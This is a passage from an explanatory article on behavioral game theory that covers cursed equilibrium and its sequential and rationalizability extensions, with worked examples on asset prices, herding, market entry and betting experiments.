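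People may also fail to learn from choices they do see. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. Friedman (1998) found that most people do not switch, although they have seen the host's choice. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) proposes a model of both this problem and the auctions, in which people follow only short chains of inference from what they know. The chain from a winning bid to others' estimates, and then to the object's value, can be too long for them.

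### Learning from prices

A market price also reflects what other people know. *Financial Markets Where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices* (Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos, 2019) applies cursedness to traders who see an asset's price but do not fully account for the information others have that it reflects.

Suppose that everyone initially expects an asset to be worth 100, and that it is actually worth 120. Each of many traders receives a private estimate that is right on average, and gives it the same weight as the initial expectation. A trader whose estimate is 130 therefore values the asset at 115. If all traders are fully cursed, the price settles at the average of these valuations:

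price = ½ × 100 + ½ × 120 = 110

Rational traders would infer from such a price that the average estimate is 120, and would bid the price up to 120. They would then agree on the asset's value and have no reason to trade on their information. Cursed traders continue to disagree and trade with one another, and the price moves only half as far as it should. A few rational traders can profit by buying after the price has risen, because it will rise further. Eyster and colleagues found that a mixture of rational and cursed traders can generate even more trade than cursed traders alone.

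Overconfident traders would trade too much as well, because they think others' estimates are poor. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2021), in *Learning from Unrealized Versus Realized Prices*, tested whether people neglect prices they can see. Some participants placed orders before the price was known, stating what they would do at each possible price, and they neglected the information in those prices. Others learned the price first and responded to it roughly as theory predicts. A low opinion of other traders should have produced neglect in both cases. The model of Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos may therefore describe investors who place orders in advance better than investors who watch the price and then decide.

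### Two sequential versions of cursedness

The 2005 model does not distinguish between seeing an action and imagining it. Two later theories extend it to games in which people move one after another and treat observed actions differently.

Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, assume that people learn from others' actions when they observe them but not when they only imagine them. Whenever a player has to act, she knows how likely each state of the world is and how often the others take each action, given everything that has happened so far. Her only mistake is to treat others' actions as unrelated to what each of them knew at the time. She takes into account that an action is more common in some states than in others only after she has observed it.

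The bet between Ann and Bob from the 2005 paper shows the difference. When they decide at the same time, a fully cursed Ann who has ruled out state 1 accepts. She hopes to win $1 in state 3, but Bob always refuses in that state, so she can only lose 20 cents in state 2. If Bob instead decides first and Ann sees him accept, then in sequential cursed equilibrium she realizes that it must be state 2 and refuses.

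Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2025), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, instead assume that people partly neglect what each action reveals, even when they see it. After every observed action,

new belief = χ × old belief + (1−χ) × Bayesian update of the old belief

Before Bob acts, Ann thinks that states 2 and 3 are equally likely. After he accepts, she still gives state 3 a probability of χ/2, when it should be zero. She therefore expects to gain

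χ/2 × $1 − (1 − χ/2) × $0.20 = $0.60χ − $0.20

and accepts if χ is above 1/3, just as she would if they decided at the same time.

| Model | Does Ann accept if both decide at once? | Does she accept after seeing Bob accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Nash equilibrium | No | No |
| Cursed equilibrium, χ above 1/3 | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential cursed equilibrium, full cursedness | Yes | No |
| Cursed sequential equilibrium, χ above 1/3 | Yes | Yes |

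Cohen and Li also wanted to remove an odd feature of the 2005 model, in which neglect disappears if a theorist describes a private signal as an imaginary player's move. In their model, people can neglect what others learned from one another's moves as well as from nature.

This can explain the mistakes in the third voting experiment if the computers count as players. Suppose that nine of the ten balls are red and q is one half. The second computer votes Red 75% of the time on average, but the participant overlooks that its vote depends on the first computer's. She thinks that both vote Blue with probability 50% × 25%, or 12.5%, although this never happens. Since the ball is probably red, guarding against two Blue votes seems more important to her than guarding against two Red ones, so she votes Red.

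### What the two versions imply for herding

In the restaurant queue, sequential cursed equilibrium gives the same result as the rational theory of 1992. The quality of a diner's meal depends only on which restaurant is better and where she goes, so she needs only the probability that A is better, given her signal and the choices she has seen. In this model she gets that probability right. The reluctance to follow others that Weizsäcker found in 2010 must have another cause, because participants in those experiments could see the earlier guesses. Foroughifar's participants also neglected a neighbor's guess that they had seen.

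Cursed sequential equilibrium does make diners reluctant to follow. Let b be the probability that a diner assigns to A, starting from her own signal. If signals are right two times in three, a choice that reveals a signal for A doubles the odds, so a Bayesian would move from b to 2b/(1+b). The cursed diner moves to

χb + (1−χ) × 2b/(1+b)

With a signal for B, her belief in A starts at 1/3. If χ is 0.6, one choice of A raises it to 40%, two raise it to 47% and three to 54%. She therefore follows the others after three choices instead of two. The table shows the values of χ below which she follows an unbroken run, alongside those in the 2005 model.

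| Revealing choices of A | 2005 model | Cursed sequential equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 1 |

The two models make nearly the same predictions for short runs, so a short urn experiment could hardly distinguish them. Their predictions differ for long queues, where only cursed sequential equilibrium predicts that enough revealing choices will persuade everyone who is not fully cursed.

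Neither version produces double counting. Suppose again that χ is 0.6 and the first three diners have gone to A. The fourth goes to A whatever her signal is. In cursed sequential equilibrium, the fifth diner knows this, so she learns nothing from the fourth's choice. If her own signal is for B, she thinks there is a 54% chance that A is better, and she would think the same if she were the hundredth diner. She underestimates how much a choice depends on the chooser's signal, but she understands how it depends on earlier choices. A naive diner understands that choices depend on signals but neglects the influence of earlier choices.

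A failure of contingent reasoning might still contribute to double counting. To recognize that the fourth diner was only copying, the fifth has to imagine what the fourth would have done with the opposite signal. But this cannot be the only obstacle, because March and Ziegelmeyer's well-informed participants followed copying computers too readily even when they had a sheet listing the alternative guesses.

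### Cursedness without equilibrium

Cursed equilibrium assumes that players know how often others take each action but make errors when inferring the private information behind those actions. The two assumptions fit together awkwardly, because people with enough experience to know how others act should also have noticed their own losses. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li keep the inference error but drop the assumption that players correctly forecast others' behavior.

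They adapt rationalizability, an older idea that starts with every possible action and repeatedly removes those that no reasonable belief could justify. Their version uses cursed responses. A cursed response is the action that seems best to someone who treats others' actions as unrelated to the state. An action survives a round if it is a cursed response to some belief in which others take only actions that have survived so far. The process relies on everyone knowing that everyone else responds this way, but nobody needs to have seen the game played before.

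Cohen and Li illustrate this with two players who decide whether to enter a market. Conditions are good with probability ¾ and bad with probability ¼. The first player knows the conditions and enters only if they are good. The second player doesn't know them. She gets nothing if she stays out, and if she enters, her payoff is as follows.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First player enters | 1 | 1 |
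| First player stays out | −1 | −5 |

A rational second player realizes that the first stays out only when conditions are bad. Entering is therefore worth

¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−5) = −½

and she stays out. A cursed player also expects the first player to stay out a quarter of the time, but thinks that conditions would then be no worse than usual. She values entering alone at ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × (−5) = −2, so entering seems to be worth

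¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = ¼

and she enters. With partial cursedness, she values entry at −½ + ¾χ and enters if χ is above 2/3. In this game each theory leaves only one action, and the two actions are opposites.

The example also separates cursedness from level-k thinking. A level-1 player enters only if she assumes the first player enters at least two thirds of the time, so she stays out if she expects him to enter half the time. A level-2 player thinks the first player responds sensibly to what he knows, so she draws the correct inference from his absence and stays out, whatever level 0 does. A cursed player makes the mistake however many steps she reasons through, because she makes it each time she works out her own best response.

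Cursed rationalizability sometimes allows behavior that cursed equilibrium rules out. Cohen and Li construct a betting game in which nobody bets in any cursed equilibrium, but people with χ of at least one half may bet if they have different expectations about one another. In games where each player wants to do more when others do more, however, the highest and lowest actions that cursed rationalizability allows are cursed equilibria, so the two theories set the same upper and lower limits on behavior.

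To apply the theory to experiments, Cohen and Li add the requirement that players initially think every action by others is possible. Otherwise a buyer in the takeover game could justify any offer by being sure that the seller would refuse it. With this addition, the theory gives the same bids as full cursedness in the takeover game and in Avery and Kagel's auctions. In one version of those auctions, the object was worth an extra $1 to one of the bidders. In the rational equilibrium, that bidder always wins. Fully cursed bidders each add the average of the other's number to their own, so she wins whenever her number is less than 1 below her rival's, which happens 78% of the time. In the experiment, she won between 62% and 71% of the time.

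Søvik (2009) tested a betting game with four equally likely states, in which not betting pays each player 1.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's payoff if both bet | 32 | −28 | 20 | −16 |
| Bob's payoff if both bet | −32 | 28 | −20 | 16 |

Ann knows only whether the state is in the first pair (1 or 2) or the second (3 or 4). Bob can identify states 1 and 4 but cannot tell 2 from 3. He refuses in state 1, so when Ann knows the state is 1 or 2, a bet can take place only in state 2, where she loses. She should therefore refuse, which means Bob should refuse in states 2 and 3, and so on until no bets take place. Fully cursed players skip this reasoning and bet whenever the payoffs look good on average, which they do for everyone except Bob in state 1.

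Many of Søvik's participants did bet, and they bet less often in situations where players must be more cursed for the theory to rule out refusing. But the theory rules out refusing only for people who are almost fully cursed. When Ann can't tell state 1 from state 2, for example, she must bet only if her χ is at least 29/30. In another treatment, a player whose offer to bet was refused received 0 instead of 1, and betting fell by 20 to 27 percentage points in the situations where players were uncertain of the state. Cohen and Li find this consistent with a population in which people differ in χ, but they acknowledge that none of these experiments can distinguish their theory from cursed equilibrium.

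Cohen and Li prefer to think of cursedness as a pure error of inference. A cursed bidder knows that high estimates lead her rivals to bid high, but forgets that those estimates also affect what the object is worth to her. This view fits the people who kept overbidding against their own past bids. It does not cover the card experiment, which had no other players, and Cohen and Li doubt that a simple model built on game theory could.

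Even without assuming equilibrium, diners would not infer naively if they all had the same χ and knew it. The first diner in the queue follows her signal, the second can work this out, the third can work out how the second responds, and so on. A naive diner departs from this reasoning because she draws full inferences from others' choices but thinks everyone ahead of her drew none.
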